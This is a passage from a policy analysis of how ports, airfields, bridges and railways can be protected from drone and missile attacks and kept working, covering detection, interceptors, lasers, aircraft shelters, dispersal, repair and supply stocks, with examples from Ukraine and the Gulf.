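Long periods of waiting have the same effect. Reuter and colleagues calculate that a 1% error rate produces about 36 false one-second alarms an hour, or 864 a day. If one drone a day flew within range for ten seconds and the software recognised it in eight of them, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the false ones to about one every 12 days if the errors were independent, but they aren't, because a chainsaw can run for minutes. The software mistook 16% of chainsaw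 clips and 14% of insect clips for drones. Reuter and colleagues suggest merging alarms over time and combining microphones with other sensors.

People also mistake other things for drones. Euronews (2025) found that drone-related disruptions at European airports quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025. The Dutch newspaper Trouw checked about 60 reported sightings in 11 countries from August to November 2025 (The Moscow Times, 2025). Four involved confirmed Russian drones, at least 14 turned out to be ordinary aircraft or other harmless things, and Trouw could not verify the origin of 40. Some of those 40 may have been real drones that left no trace, so the list does not give the rate of false alarms, but an airport has to respond to every sighting.

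Misidentifying an object can close a site even when there is no attack. In February 2026 the US border agency fired an anti-drone laser near El Paso, Texas, at what it took for a drug cartel's drone. The object appears to have been a party balloon, and aviation officials closed the airspace for several hours, according to Michigan Public (2026). About two weeks later the military used a laser to shoot down one of the border agency's own drones, and officials closed more airspace, Michigan Public reported.

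### Jamming, guns and interceptor drones

Jamming drowns out the radio signals that a drone depends on, or replaces them with false ones. It uses little more than electricity and can affect many drones at once. It works best on drones that need a pilot's link all the way to the target, which autonomous drones do not. RSIS judged in July 2026 that Russian jamming had not kept up with Ukrainian drones that aim themselves. Asia Times reports that fibre-guided drones are immune to jamming, though the fibre can break and limits their range.

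Jamming satellite navigation is still useful, because a drone that loses it has to estimate its position. If the error is 1% of the distance flown, a drone that flies 100 kilometres without other guidance ends up about a kilometre off course. That will usually save a particular crane or fuel tank, but the drone still comes down somewhere. Kaszeta mentions allegations that Russian jamming diverted Ukrainian drones into Lithuania. Jamming also disrupts the navigation of ships and aircraft using the site.

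Guns are cheap to fire but have to be close to the drone's path. Ukraine sends mobile crews to meet incoming drones and has begun to use turrets that aim themselves. One, the Sky Sentinel, can shoot down even Russia's jet drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*. A propeller drone that flies straight over a gun with a three-kilometre range is within reach for two minutes, and a jet drone for just over one. Drones can also fly too high for guns. RSIS notes that Ukrainian units have experimented with launching Hornet drones from weather balloons.

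Interceptor drones, which ram other drones or explode beside them, did much to improve Ukraine's defences in early 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% between February and March, and that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. Russia then turned to jet drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. An interceptor usually has to be faster than its target to catch it, so many of the cheap models struggle to catch jet drones. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the jet drones.

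Ukraine's interception rates fell and then recovered. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) gives the figures up to March. Later figures come from *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) and *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026).

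| Period | Jet drones stopped | Other drones stopped | All drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | no separate figure | no separate figure | 80% |
| March 2026 | no separate figure | no separate figure | 90% |
| September 2026 | 55% | no figure | no figure |
| October 2026 | 66% | 89% | 75% |
| One week in late November 2026 | 77% | 91% | about 83% |
| Early December 2026 | 80% | 95–100% | no figure |

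All these figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have reason to present them favourably. The totals may also not be comparable, since some include decoys and drones that jamming brought down. The commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, gave the 95–100% figure for ordinary drones at a press conference, and it is higher than the army's own figure from a week earlier. But he called the 20% of jet drones that got through "a bloody awful situation".

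The number of drones that get through matters more to a port than the share that do. In October Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones, and the rates imply that about 60% were jets. About 43 jet drones a day got through that month, compared with about 36 a day (255 in total) in the November week. The share that got through had fallen by a third, but the daily number fell by only about 15% because Russia was launching more jet drones.

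F-16 fighters shoot down 40% of the jet drones that Ukraine destroys, Fenbert reports, and the fighters' air-to-air missiles are running short. Most of these missiles cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, while the cheapest interceptor drone costs about $1,000. Ukraine has therefore recovered much of its interception rate against jet drones partly by using scarcer and more expensive weapons, which would be hard to sustain over a long campaign.

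In the Gulf, cost and supply were the main problems. According to Livingstone, the United States and its allies used up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days in 2026, then asked Ukraine for help with cheaper interceptors.

### Lasers and microwaves

Lasers and microwave weapons could solve the price problem because they use electricity instead of ammunition. The Cipher Brief's *America Is Fighting the Wrong Drone War* argues for more spending on both lasers and jammers, and estimates that the US budget may include about $7.5 billion for drone defence in 2026.

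A laser heats one spot on a drone until a part burns through or breaks. In November 2025 the British government announced that its DragonFire laser had shot down drones flying at up to 650 kilometres an hour, at about £10 a shot, and that it would fit the weapon to a warship by 2027. Israel's military received its first Iron Beam laser the next month. Weaker Israeli lasers had already shot down dozens of drones from Lebanon in 2024.

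A laser can hit only one drone at a time, and fog, rain, dust and smoke weaken the beam. If a laser reaches five kilometres, needs five seconds to destroy a drone and takes two more to aim at the next, it could shoot down about 14 propeller drones before the rest arrived, but only about eight jet drones. The price per shot leaves out the price of the weapon. If a laser costs £50 million to buy and run and destroys 1,000 drones in its lifetime, each drone destroyed costs £50,000, which is less than the price of most missiles but far more than that of an interceptor drone.

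High-power microwave weapons send out a burst of radio energy that disrupts or burns out electronics. The beam is wide, so it can disable several drones at once, and it works on autonomous and fibre-guided drones because it damages the circuits instead of blocking a signal. In August 2025 the American company Epirus disabled 61 drones in a demonstration in Indiana, 49 of them with a single pulse. In April 2025 the British government reported that a similar weapon had defeated two swarms in a trial in Wales, at about 10 pence a shot.

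The British weapon reaches only about one kilometre, so a large port would need several. Shielding can protect a drone's electronics, but it adds weight, and small drones can carry little extra. The defender also has to keep the beam away from its own equipment and from passing aircraft. Both results come from trials in which the testers chose the drones and the time, so they are weak evidence of how the weapons would perform over months at a working port. In 1994 Libicki listed such weapons among his doubts about small machines, and that doubt looks reasonable after the trials.

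### Nets and harbour barriers

Ukraine has hung fishing nets over roads near the front, where they tangle the propellers of FPV drones. Asia Times reports that fishermen and farmers elsewhere in Europe donated many of the nets, and that the government planned to cover about 4,000 kilometres of road by the end of 2026. Nets need no power or ammunition and cause no false alarms.

Nets also need constant repair. RSIS reports that FPV drones have flown through holes and open ends to attack the vehicles under the nets, and suggests that later drones might carry tools to cut them. A heavier drone can break through the mesh or set off a large charge against it. RSIS considers it extremely expensive to cover every supply route far behind the front, where mid-range drones attack. Nets probably make most sense on the last stretch of road before the front and over a few places where lorries stop.

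Harbours can use floating booms against uncrewed boats and underwater nets against submerged ones, but any barrier has to open for ships. On December 7, 1941, the US Navy had a net across the entrance to Pearl Harbor. The crew opened the gate before dawn to let minesweepers in and left it open for hours, and at least one Japanese midget submarine got inside. If a port handles 20 ship movements a day and each needs the gate open for half an hour, the barrier is open for ten hours a day. Storms and tides also damage barriers, and nets that reach the seabed are heavy and collect weed.

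### Searching roads, runways and seabeds

After an attack, crews have to search the site before they can reopen it. On soft ground, a person with a metal detector typically clears only some tens of square metres a day. At 50 square metres each per day, 100 people would need 27 days to clear 135,000 square metres, the area of a runway 3,000 metres long and 45 wide.

Pavement is much easier to search, because nobody can bury a mine in intact concrete without leaving a mark. A vehicle that inspects a strip five metres wide at 10 kilometres an hour could check the same runway in nine passes, taking under three hours. Craters and debris slow the search. The JP233, which British bombers used against Iraqi airfields in 1991, scattered small mines among the craters to delay repair crews.

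Roads take longer to check because they are long and have verges. A patrol moving at 10 kilometres an hour for 12 hours a day covers 120 kilometres, so Russia would need six patrols to check the whole 700-kilometre R-280 once a day. A drone could drop a new mine an hour after a patrol had passed.

Armies also have few machines for clearing mines under fire. *Successful Large-Scale Combat Operations Require Artificially Intelligent Breaching Munitions* (Carvelli, 2026) reports that an armoured engineer company in the US Army has two to four of its main mine-clearing vehicles, and that only 50% to 70% are ready at any time. The vehicle fires a rope of explosives that clears a lane about 100 metres long and eight wide. That can get tanks through a minefield, but it is a poor way to reopen a highway and would damage a runway.

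Carvelli, a US Army engineer officer, proposes swarms of small robots that carry explosives to mines and detonate beside them. Drones would find the mines by image recognition, and soldiers would supervise from a distance. In one controlled study, software recognised a Russian anti-personnel mine with 91.8% accuracy in sand, grass and rubble. Carvelli acknowledges that the study used one type of mine in artificial settings, that the robots do not yet exist, and that their range and charge size are open questions. Even if the software worked as well in war and found 92% of the mines on a road, it would miss four out of 50, and one missed mine is enough to keep lorry drivers away.

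At sea, the search can be quick. A survey drone that moves at 5.5 kilometres an hour and scans a strip 150 metres wide covers about 20 square kilometres a day, so it could scan a channel 20 kilometres long and half a kilometre wide in about 12 hours. But crews then have to inspect everything that might be a mine, usually with a camera at close range. If the channel produced the 55 alarms of the earlier example and each took an hour to inspect, inspection would take more than two days.

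Actual clearance has been much slower than this calculation suggests. After the 1991 Gulf War, an international force took about six months to clear roughly 1,300 mines off Kuwait, or about seven a day, even though Iraq had handed over charts of its minefields. The lanes at Hormuz held far fewer mines, but clearing them in 2026 still took about ten weeks after the interim deal. Crews lose time to currents, bad weather, repeat searches and the danger of attack.

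The best way to speed up a search is to map the seabed before a war. If crews have already mapped the 1,000 harmless objects in a channel, they need to check only what has appeared since. With 20 new harmless objects and five mines, the same software would raise five or six alarms, and about 82% of those would be mines. Maps go out of date as currents move sand and ships drop rubbish, so crews have to repeat the survey regularly.

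### Standing patrols of robots

The natural next step from regular surveys is to have robots guard important sites all the time, and published proposals come close to this. After drone sightings disrupted Copenhagen Airport and two Danish air bases, one of them twice, Chatham House's *A ‘Drone Wall’ is needed for Europe* (2025) called for a European system to detect and stop drones. The Cipher Brief recommends autonomous networks to counter drones. The US Air Force began using four-legged robots to patrol Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in 2021, though these only carry sensors and alert human guards.

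Patrols are most useful against weapons that move slowly or wait, because such weapons have to escape many searches. If a daily sweep has a one in ten chance of finding a device hidden at an airfield, the device has about a 4% chance of remaining hidden for 30 days. This estimate is too optimistic about the sweeps because it treats them as independent, while a device under a culvert may escape every sweep for the same reason. A drone that crosses the airfield in a minute would probably never meet a patrol.

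Patrols are practical at an airfield but much less so along a road. A robot that moves at five kilometres an hour and inspects a strip 20 metres wide covers a tenth of a square kilometre an hour. Sweeping a 10-square-kilometre airfield once a day would take five robots, or about ten if half are charging at any time. Sweeping a one-kilometre strip on each side of a 300-kilometre road would take about 500, also with half charging. Rough ground, fences and snow would raise both numbers.

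Libicki's objection that a hunter costs more than the device it hunts is strong in open country. But at a port, the comparison should include the cost of closing the port, and ten robots that shorten one closure may save more than they cost.

False alarms and security are harder problems. If the robots report every unfamiliar crate, the guards will stop responding, and armed robots could also repeat the mistakes at El Paso. NSATU warns that decoys and cyberattacks could deceive acoustic networks. A patrol fleet has the same weakness, and an attacker who took control of it would already have machines inside the fence. The case is therefore much stronger for unarmed robots that compare today's scene with yesterday's than for armed ones that choose their own targets.

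### The defence of the Kerch Bridge

Few fixed sites have had as many layers of protection for as long as Russia's bridge to Crimea. After the attack of October 2022, Russia strengthened its air defences and searched vehicles before they crossed. Two sea drones still damaged the road in July 2023 and killed two people. Trains ran again within hours, and cars used part of the road within a day, but full repairs took about three months. Russia then added booms, sunken ships and smoke generators that hid the bridge. Storms damaged some of the booms.

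The bridge remained in use for three more years. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service set off explosives against an underwater support, and traffic stopped for only a few hours. The defences also delayed traffic. The authorities closed the road during air raid alerts, sometimes for hours, and drivers queued for inspection even on quiet days.

The road arch collapsed in the November 2026 strikes, though trains were crossing again by December. Layered defences had kept this exceptionally valuable bridge open for most of four years despite repeated attacks. Russia protected the smaller bridges on the land route less well.

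## How can facilities keep working under attack?

A defence that stops nine drones in ten still lets some through, so the people who run a port or airfield have to plan for damage. They can protect what stands on the site (hardening), spread forces and supplies over more sites (dispersal), repair damage faster, or reduce the supplies that forces need. All of these take money that an armed force could spend on weapons. In the United States, this competition for money has been fiercest over concrete aircraft shelters.

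### The debate over aircraft shelters

A hardened aircraft shelter is typically a thick arch of reinforced concrete with heavy doors, large enough for one or two fighters. American interest in them goes back to Vietnam, where mortar and rocket attacks destroyed parked aircraft. Shugart and Walton (2025), in *The United States Can’t Afford to Not Harden its Air Bases*, report that the US Air Force built 373 shelters there between 1968 and 1970 and found them effective. The United States and its allies had built roughly 1,000 by the end of the Cold War. After that, American aircraft mostly flew from bases their opponents could not reach, and shelter construction almost stopped.

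China has kept building aircraft shelters. Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, and Timothy Walton of the Hudson Institute counted them on commercial satellite images. The number of hardened shelters rose from about 370 at the start of the 2010s to more than 800 when they made their count. Including lighter shelters, which hide an aircraft but won't stop a bomb, China had over 3,100, enough for most of its combat aircraft. In *Concrete Sky*, their full report of January 2025, they found more than 650 of the hardened shelters within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait. The US military had added two hardened shelters and 41 light ones in the same area, excluding South Korea, since the early 2010s.

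Other counts look higher because they include South Korea. TWZ's *Does The U.S. Need To Be Building Hardened Aircraft Shelters* cites a letter from members of Congress that put the number of new American shelters in the region over a decade at 22, against more than 400 Chinese ones. A satellite image shows where a shelter stands but not how thick its roof is, so all these counts compare construction effort better than protection.

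Shugart and Walton argue for aircraft shelters largely on cost. A shelter for the new B-21 bomber would cost about $30 million, and the bomber costs more than $600 million, so the shelter would pay for itself if it cut the chance of losing the aircraft by five percentage points. They calculate that if the Air Force bought one fewer B-21 a year for five years, it could build 100 shelters in the United States. Buying one fewer fighter a year would pay for 20 shelters a year in the western Pacific, which implies about $5 million each.

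Shelters also raise the attacker's costs. *Mass Drone Attack On Exposed Russian Bombers* (Trevithick, 2025) cites a Hudson estimate that ten missiles, each scattering small bombs over a circle about 140 metres wide, could destroy every aircraft in the open and the main fuel stores at a large base. With shelters, the attacker usually has to use one accurate missile for each target. In *Calls for tougher US bunkers, hangars go back years, analysts say*, Shugart told Seck that such a missile might cost $20 million, four times as much as the shelter it destroys.

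General Kenneth Wilsbach, the US Air Force's chief of staff, disagrees. In 2023, when he commanded its forces in the Pacific, he recalled that American aircraft had wrecked Iraq's shelters in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Seck, he added that a 2,000-pound bomb could go through their roofs. In Breaking Defense's *USAF Chief Wilsbach on hardened shelters, T-7 flight and F-35 delays* (2026), he argued that both sides can destroy anything less than about 100 feet underground. He said that "the shelter doesn't go anywhere" and that he would rather buy air defenses.

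According to FlightGlobal, Hudson's answer on Iraq is that five weeks of strikes destroyed only 63% of the country's hardened shelters, although the American-led coalition controlled the sky. Wilsbach's example also involves a 2,000-pound bomb, which weighs about 18 times as much as a Shahed drone's warhead, and small charges do poorly against thick concrete. His objection therefore applies strongly to an opponent with many accurate missiles, such as China, but weakly to one that relies on drones. A shelter is useful against drones if it forces the attacker to use a more expensive weapon.

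Shelters partly fix forces in place, because nobody can move them when the threat moves. Many of the Cold War shelters in Germany stand on airfields that air forces no longer use. But aircraft can move between shelters. If ten aircraft change places at night among 30 closed shelters, an attacker who can't tell which are occupied has to hit all 30 to be sure of hitting the ten aircraft. At Shugart's prices, the missiles would cost $600 million and the shelters $150 million.

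Shelters alone don't keep an airfield working. Shugart and Walton concede that hardening is relatively expensive and that some other protective measures are more cost-effective. They also warn against relying on a single measure, because aircraft also need fuel, ammunition, mechanics and a runway.

In *Flipping the Script*, Walton and Patt (2026) recommend strengthening a few key airfields and leaving others lightly defended. They simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in about 2035. Adding nearly 500 aircraft to the planned US Air Force helped little, because China destroyed so many aircraft on the ground. When the same extra money, about $100 billion, went to several changes, including better-protected airfields, the US force defeated the invasion. The simulation made these changes together, so it can't show how much the airfields contributed. Walton and Patt were also testing their own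 proposal.

Both sides of the debate accept the use of nets. Wilsbach said that nets work and are "really cheap", and that they can keep a drone costing a few hundred dollars away from a $2 billion aircraft.

### Spreading aircraft over more airfields

The US Air Force's main plan for dispersal is Agile Combat Employment. TWZ's *Plans For New Hardened Aircraft Shelters Notably Absent* describes it as irregular, unpredictable deployment to a growing number of bases, combined with camouflage and deception. A large base keeps the heavy workshops and the main stocks. Small teams fly with a few aircraft to simpler airfields, refuel and rearm them there, and try to leave before an opponent can find and hit them. To keep the teams small, the Air Force trains people to do more than one job, so a mechanic might also refuel aircraft or stand guard.

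Spreading operations across several small airfields takes more people, fuel and spare parts than running one big base. Staffing a guard post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for rest, so ten posts at one base need 50 people, while ten posts at each of six small airfields need 300.

An air force also needs more spare parts when it spreads its aircraft over several airfields. Suppose a base needs an average of six replacements of some part between deliveries, and failures happen at random. It must hold ten to be about 95% sure of having enough. If the same aircraft are spread over six airfields, each airfield needs one on average but must hold three to be equally sure, for a total of 18 instead of ten.

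Fuel is the heaviest supply a small airfield needs. An F-35A carries about 8 tonnes, so eight of them flying twice a day could use nearly 130 tonnes daily. A C-130 transport lifts roughly 19 tonnes, so delivering that fuel by air would take about seven flights a day. Ships and pipelines deliver fuel far more efficiently, but the airfield then depends on a port or pipeline that the attacker can also hit.

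Each new site competes with the main bases for money. General Kevin Schneider, the US Air Force's commander in the Pacific, said in 2025 that he had to choose between repairing the big base at Kadena in Japan and restoring an old wartime airfield on the island of Tinian. *The Battle for Wake Island 2025*, a study of a remote Pacific airfield by Howard, an Air Force major, finds that such airfields are underfunded and underprepared because higher-priority missions take the resources.

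In the summer of 2025, the Air Force tested dispersal in an exercise with more than 12,000 people at about 50 locations, mostly in the Pacific. An exercise can show whether crews can move and work from unfamiliar places, but not whether they could do so under attack. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Air Force’s Implementation of Logistics Requirements* (2026) examined supply for dispersed operations in the Pacific, but the whole report is classified.

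The war with Iran offered some discouraging public evidence about dispersal. Trevithick (2026), in *Bunkers For U.S. Bases In Middle East Now A Top Priority*, points out that American forces still operated mainly from a few large, well-known bases. Early warning aircraft kept parking in the same places on the taxiways of Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, and on March 27 an Iranian strike destroyed one worth up to $500 million. The loss reflects a failure to disperse more than a flaw in dispersal itself, but it suggests that dispersal is hard to carry out in a real campaign, even for a force that has made it official policy.

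Cheap drones may also weaken the case for dispersal. It works well against an opponent with a limited stock of expensive missiles, who may not want to use one on an airfield with four fighters. An opponent with thousands of cheap drones has less reason to ration them. The small airfield will probably have fewer guns and sensors, and no shelters. Its best protection is that the opponent may not know it is in use, but satellites and scout drones are making that harder to hide.

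Some air forces move out of range instead, but this reduces their capacity over the battle area. Shugart and Walton estimate that forward airfields allow three to five times as much capacity there as distant ones. Russia faced a similar drawback when it moved its bombers to the Far East.

### Smaller ports, beaches and other roads

Ukraine has tried the small-port option on a large scale. When its Black Sea ports closed in 2022, exporters turned to Izmail and Reni on the Danube, which had handled about 5.5 million tonnes of cargo in 2021. The two ports and their smaller neighbours handled about 16.5 million tonnes in 2022 and 32 million in 2023. The route was more expensive because the river ports take smaller ships, and barges had to carry much of the cargo to larger ones. Russian drones began to attack the Danube ports in the summer of 2023, once they had become important. Much of the trade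 went back to Odesa after Ukraine opened its own sea route.

Armies have a harder time using small ports than grain traders do. A large military vehicle ship needs at least about 10 metres of water, and tanks need a quay and roads that can take their weight. Planners can deepen a few secondary harbours and strengthen their quays before a war, but the cost is hard to justify in peacetime.

If no port is available, armies can unload over a beach using floating piers and small craft, but this can be fragile. The US military's temporary pier off Gaza cost roughly $230 million and opened in mid-May 2024, but high seas broke it apart within about ten days. Although nobody sank it, weather and problems with onward distribution kept it out of use for most of the two months before the military gave it up in July. It worked for about 20 days and delivered nearly 9,000 tonnes of aid, or some 450 tonnes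 per working day. The Allies landed far more over the Normandy beaches in 1944, but they had thousands of vessels and control of the air.

Dispersing supplies on land has drawbacks when drones hunt vehicles. RSIS argues that moving depots back or splitting them up may not help for long, because convoys from every depot must still cross long, lightly guarded stretches of road. Splitting loads among smaller vehicles limits what one drone can destroy but requires many more drivers. One driver can move 20 tonnes in a large lorry, but moving the same load in two-tonne pickups takes ten. Alternative railways are even scarcer than alternative roads, and one 1,000-tonne train carries as much as 50 large lorries.

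### Stocks at the far end

Stocks near the front can keep an army supplied when its port is attacked, and they last much longer under attrition than under a complete closure. Suppose an army uses 1,000 tonnes of supplies a day and has 30,000 tonnes in store. If its port closes completely, the stock lasts 30 days. If the port can handle 1,200 tonnes a day when open and attacks cut its availability to 60%, it still delivers 720 tonnes a day. The army then draws only 280 tonnes a day from its stock, which lasts about 107 days.

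The United States stores whole sets of brigade equipment abroad so that troops can fly in without having to wait for ships to bring their equipment. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an armoured brigade from the US state of Georgia flew to Germany and took over tanks and other vehicles that the Army kept there. Storing equipment this way is expensive, because an army has to buy a second set and maintain it for years. The set may also be on the wrong continent when war comes.

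Supply depots are also targets. In September 2024 Ukrainian drones set off a huge explosion at a Russian ammunition depot at Toropets, nearly 500 kilometres from Ukraine. Burying stocks or dividing them among many small depots reduces the loss from one strike, but makes them more expensive to guard and slower to use.

### How fast can crews repair the damage?

Air forces have practised runway repair for decades. Teams first survey the damage and any unexploded bombs, increasingly with small drones. Engineers then look for the shortest usable strip, which for a fighter can be about 1,500 metres long and 15 metres wide. That is a sixth of the area of a runway 3,000 metres long and 45 metres wide. If a dozen craters were scattered at random over the runway, a strip of that size would contain two on average, and the engineers would choose one with fewer.

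Specialists make unexploded bombs safe, and sweepers clear debris. Crews saw around each crater, break out the lifted slabs, fill the hole and cap it with fast-setting concrete, which can bear aircraft after about two hours. They then mark the strip and restore the lights. An older American standard called for filling three large craters in about four hours. Newer plans, written with cluster weapons in mind, call for filling as many as 120 small craters in roughly seven hours.

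These targets assume trained crews, working machines and enough concrete on site. They also assume that nobody attacks the crews, who spend hours in the open close to each other. A drone that does little to the runway can still force them to take cover. Damage to other facilities usually takes longer to repair:

| Damage | Time to resume traffic | What reopened |
|---|---|---|
| Several runway craters | 4 to 7 hours (American targets) | a strip long enough for fighters |
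| 12 metres of railway track, Kyiv | half a day | the whole track |
| Collapsed motorway bridge, Philadelphia, 2023 | 12 days | temporary lanes |
| Port of Cherbourg after German demolition, 1944 | about 3 weeks | the first cargo, by small craft |
| Ship channel blocked by a fallen bridge, Baltimore, 2024 | 11 weeks | the full width |

The two American accidents happened in peacetime, with contractors and heavy cranes close by. Builders at Philadelphia could fill the gap under the road instead of replacing the bridge because it did not cross a river. Military engineers can cross short gaps more quickly. An armoured bridge-layer, for example, can span about 20 metres in a few minutes. Longer crossings need pontoons or ferries, which slow traffic.

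A port with intact docks is still unusable if ships can't reach it, and repair crews at the docks can't fix that. The Allies captured Antwerp's docks almost undamaged in September 1944, but the first convoy docked only in late November, after they had taken the banks of the river leading to the port and cleared the river of mines.

### Ukraine's railways

Ukraine's railways are the best measured case of repair under sustained attack. Hodunova (2026), in *Russia attacked Ukrainian rail infrastructure more than 1,000 times in 2025*, cites the state railway company's figure of nearly 1,200 attacks in 2025, or about 3.3 a day, and reports 352 in the two months before late April 2026, or nearly six a day. Centre for Economic Strategy's *Russia makes more precise drones* quotes the leader of a repair team in Kyiv as saying that crews fully restored traffic half a day after a missile destroyed 12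 metres of track. Ukrinform's *Around 130,000 railway infrastructure facilities damaged since start of war* says that crews often repair track and overhead lines within hours.

If each attack cut one line for half a day, an average of one or two lines would have been cut at any time in 2025 and about three in early 2026. That is few for a network of some 20,000 kilometres, where trains can often go around a break. Damage was worse on some nights. After one mass attack on several regions, crews reopened most of the damaged sections, but trains were still taking detours around a badly damaged stretch in the Zhytomyr region, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrzaliznytsia restores most of damaged sections after night attack*. Nieczypor (2026), in *Massive Russian attacks on railway infrastructure*, describes damage to four railway substations and several bridges in one night in March 2026.

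Ukraine's rail freight fell by 11.7% in the first eight months of 2025 compared with a year earlier. The country's statistics service gave no reason. Russian advances on mines and factories in the east and changes in the harvest probably also reduced the amount of freight to carry. Even if the attacks caused the whole drop, the railways still carried nearly nine-tenths of the previous year's freight.

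Trains are harder to replace than track, because crews can lay standard rails from stock but carriages have to come from a factory. Between January 2025 and March 2026, Russian strikes damaged 209 locomotives, 239 passenger carriages and 371 freight wagons, or about 14 locomotives and 16 carriages a month. The railway company said it was losing carriages faster than it could replace them, according to Euromaidan Press' *After more than 1,200 Russian strikes on Ukraine's railway* (2026). Russia was adapting too. Of the 41 railway targets it hit in the first days of March, 17 were locomotives, carriages or wagons.

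Railway workers are also at risk, and forty had died on duty by April 2026. When a drone comes close, trains stop and passengers get off until the danger has passed, which puts some routes hours behind schedule. In parts of the east and south, buses have replaced trains because buses can change their route. Good repair work has kept Ukraine's tracks open, but each year there are fewer carriages and journeys are slower.

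The total damage is uncertain. The railway company counts nearly 17,300 facilities and vehicles damaged or destroyed since 2022, while the ministry responsible gives about 130,000. The ministry probably counts individual parts, such as poles and lengths of track, so the two figures can't be treated as low and high estimates of the same total.

### Forces that need less

A force that consumes less can survive on a damaged supply line. In the earlier example, an army that cut its use from 1,000 to 900 tonnes a day would draw 180 tonnes a day from its stock instead of 280, so the stock would last 167 days rather than 107. Cutting use by 10% would give the army 56% more time because the port already delivers most of what it needs.

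Small drones can considerably reduce the weight of munitions an army has to move. If the 4 million that Ukraine reportedly made and deployed in 2025 weighed 4 kilograms each, they came to about 44 tonnes a day. An army that fires 5,000 large artillery shells a day, at about 50 kilograms each with their propellant, needs 250 tonnes. But drones don't replace shells one for one, since shells fly in any weather and can't be jammed, and both armies in Ukraine still fire large numbers of shells.

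Most of an armoured force's supplies are fuel. Filling one American M1 tank takes about 1.5 tonnes, the weight of 375 of those drones. An army that fought with fewer tanks and more drones would need much less fuel, though it might find it harder to take ground. Its drone crews would still need water, transport and as much food as tank crews.

Robots can also take over the last few kilometres of supply, which are the most dangerous. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 11, 2026* (2026) cites the Ukrainian commander-in-chief's figure of 12,500 front-line tasks by ground robots, apparently in May alone, or about 400 a day. The figure doesn't separate supply from other work. Robots reduce driver deaths, but the cargo still has to reach the point where the robots are loaded.

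Uncrewed forces need frequent software updates and a supply of batteries, motors, cameras and chips, many of them from China, which older forces could largely do without. Charging the batteries takes little fuel. For 11,000 drones a day, each using a 0.18 kilowatt-hour battery, it would take about 2,000 kilowatt-hours, which a generator can produce from about 600 litres of diesel. It is harder to get a little power, a few spare parts and the right software to each of hundreds of scattered crews, who stop flying if any one of these is missing.

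Larger drones may bring back the problem of depending on runways. Some of the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is buying to fly beside its fighters need runways, and in 2026 members of Congress worried about whether the jets would survive on the ground. Walton and Patt propose building part of the force around weapons that need no runway, such as missiles on lorries. Those units would be much harder to find than an airfield, but the lorries need roads, fuel and new missiles, so the force would depend less on airfields and more on roads.

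### What each measure costs, and who has chosen it

The prices below come from different years and projects, so they give only an idea of scale.

| Measure | Cost | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets over parked aircraft | very low, according to Wilsbach | aircraft, against small drones | heavier drones |
| Weather shelter for a B-21 | about $0.6 million | aircraft, against sun and storms | almost any explosive |
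| Hardened fighter shelter | about $5 million | one or two aircraft, against drones and cluster weapons | one heavy, accurate missile |
| Hardened B-21 shelter | about $30 million | one bomber | one heavy, accurate missile |
| More airfields | extra guards, fuel and parts at each | the force, against one large blow | many cheap drones |
| Repair crews | pay, machines and materials | the time a facility is open | attacks on the crews |
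| Forward stocks | a second set of supplies or equipment | the troops, for weeks or months | strikes on the depot |

Nets and repair crews probably give the most for the money against cheap drones. Hardening is the next best value for aircraft that are few and hard to replace. Trevithick (2026), in *Hardened Shelters Critical To Survival Of USAF's Tanker Fleet*, reports an independent study that supports this for refuelling tankers. Dispersal helps most against heavy missiles and least against drones. Stocks do not protect the port, but they are the only one of these measures that keeps troops supplied while it is shut.

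By late 2026 China had invested most in shelters. Russia built hardened ones at Khmeimim in 2018 and 2019, after drone attacks there, and later at bases nearer Ukraine. Ukraine relied mainly on repair and on moving its aircraft often. Finland practises flying fighters from stretches of motorway, an old form of dispersal that uses roads the country needs anyway.

Operation Spider Web and the losses in the Gulf revived the American debate but at first changed little in practice. In March 2026 the defence secretary made building more bunkers in the Middle East a priority. The US military asked companies for ready-made ones they could deliver to Jordan within weeks, while work on underground buildings at Al Udeid in Qatar will not start before 2028. These projects mainly protect people and equipment. Peck (2026) also reports in *Under threat of air strikes, US looks to bolster base infrastructure*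 that the military was looking at 3D-printed buildings, after Air Force officials admitted that troop housing in the region had not been designed for such threats.

Aircraft have had less protection. *Netting To Shield F-35s At Tyndall AFB From Drone Attacks* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the plans for nets at that Florida base as tentative in November. In August the Air Force gave Conti Federal $49.8 million to build 80 shelters for the B-21 programme at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, but these protect against weather (Singsit, 2026, *Conti Federal to build environmental shelters for B-21 at Ellsworth*). Defense Daily's *Appropriations Language Directs USAF To Consider Ramping Up Hardened Shelters For Aircraft* reports that Congress had already asked the Air Force to consider more hardened shelters and had doubts about open-sided ones. Congress also authorised $289 million for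 hardened shelters on Guam that the Air Force had not requested.

Money only partly explains the US shortage of aircraft shelters. A Hudson analysis put the cost of strengthening airfields across the Pacific at $9 billion to $10.5 billion. *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Construction Program* (Bell and Kolbe, 2026) requested $11.1 billion for Air Force and Space Force construction in a single year, more than three times the previous request. Shugart also blames culture, saying in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF’s ‘Aircraft Shelter Gap’ with China Creates a Flaw in Deterrence* that the Air Force would "rather spend money on combat aircraft than on concrete". Congress also approves construction separately from the rest of the budget, and under a 1948 agreement the Army defends air bases against attack from the air. As a result, no single service compares the value of a shelter with that of an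 interceptor or an extra airfield.

### Who pays when the facility is civilian?

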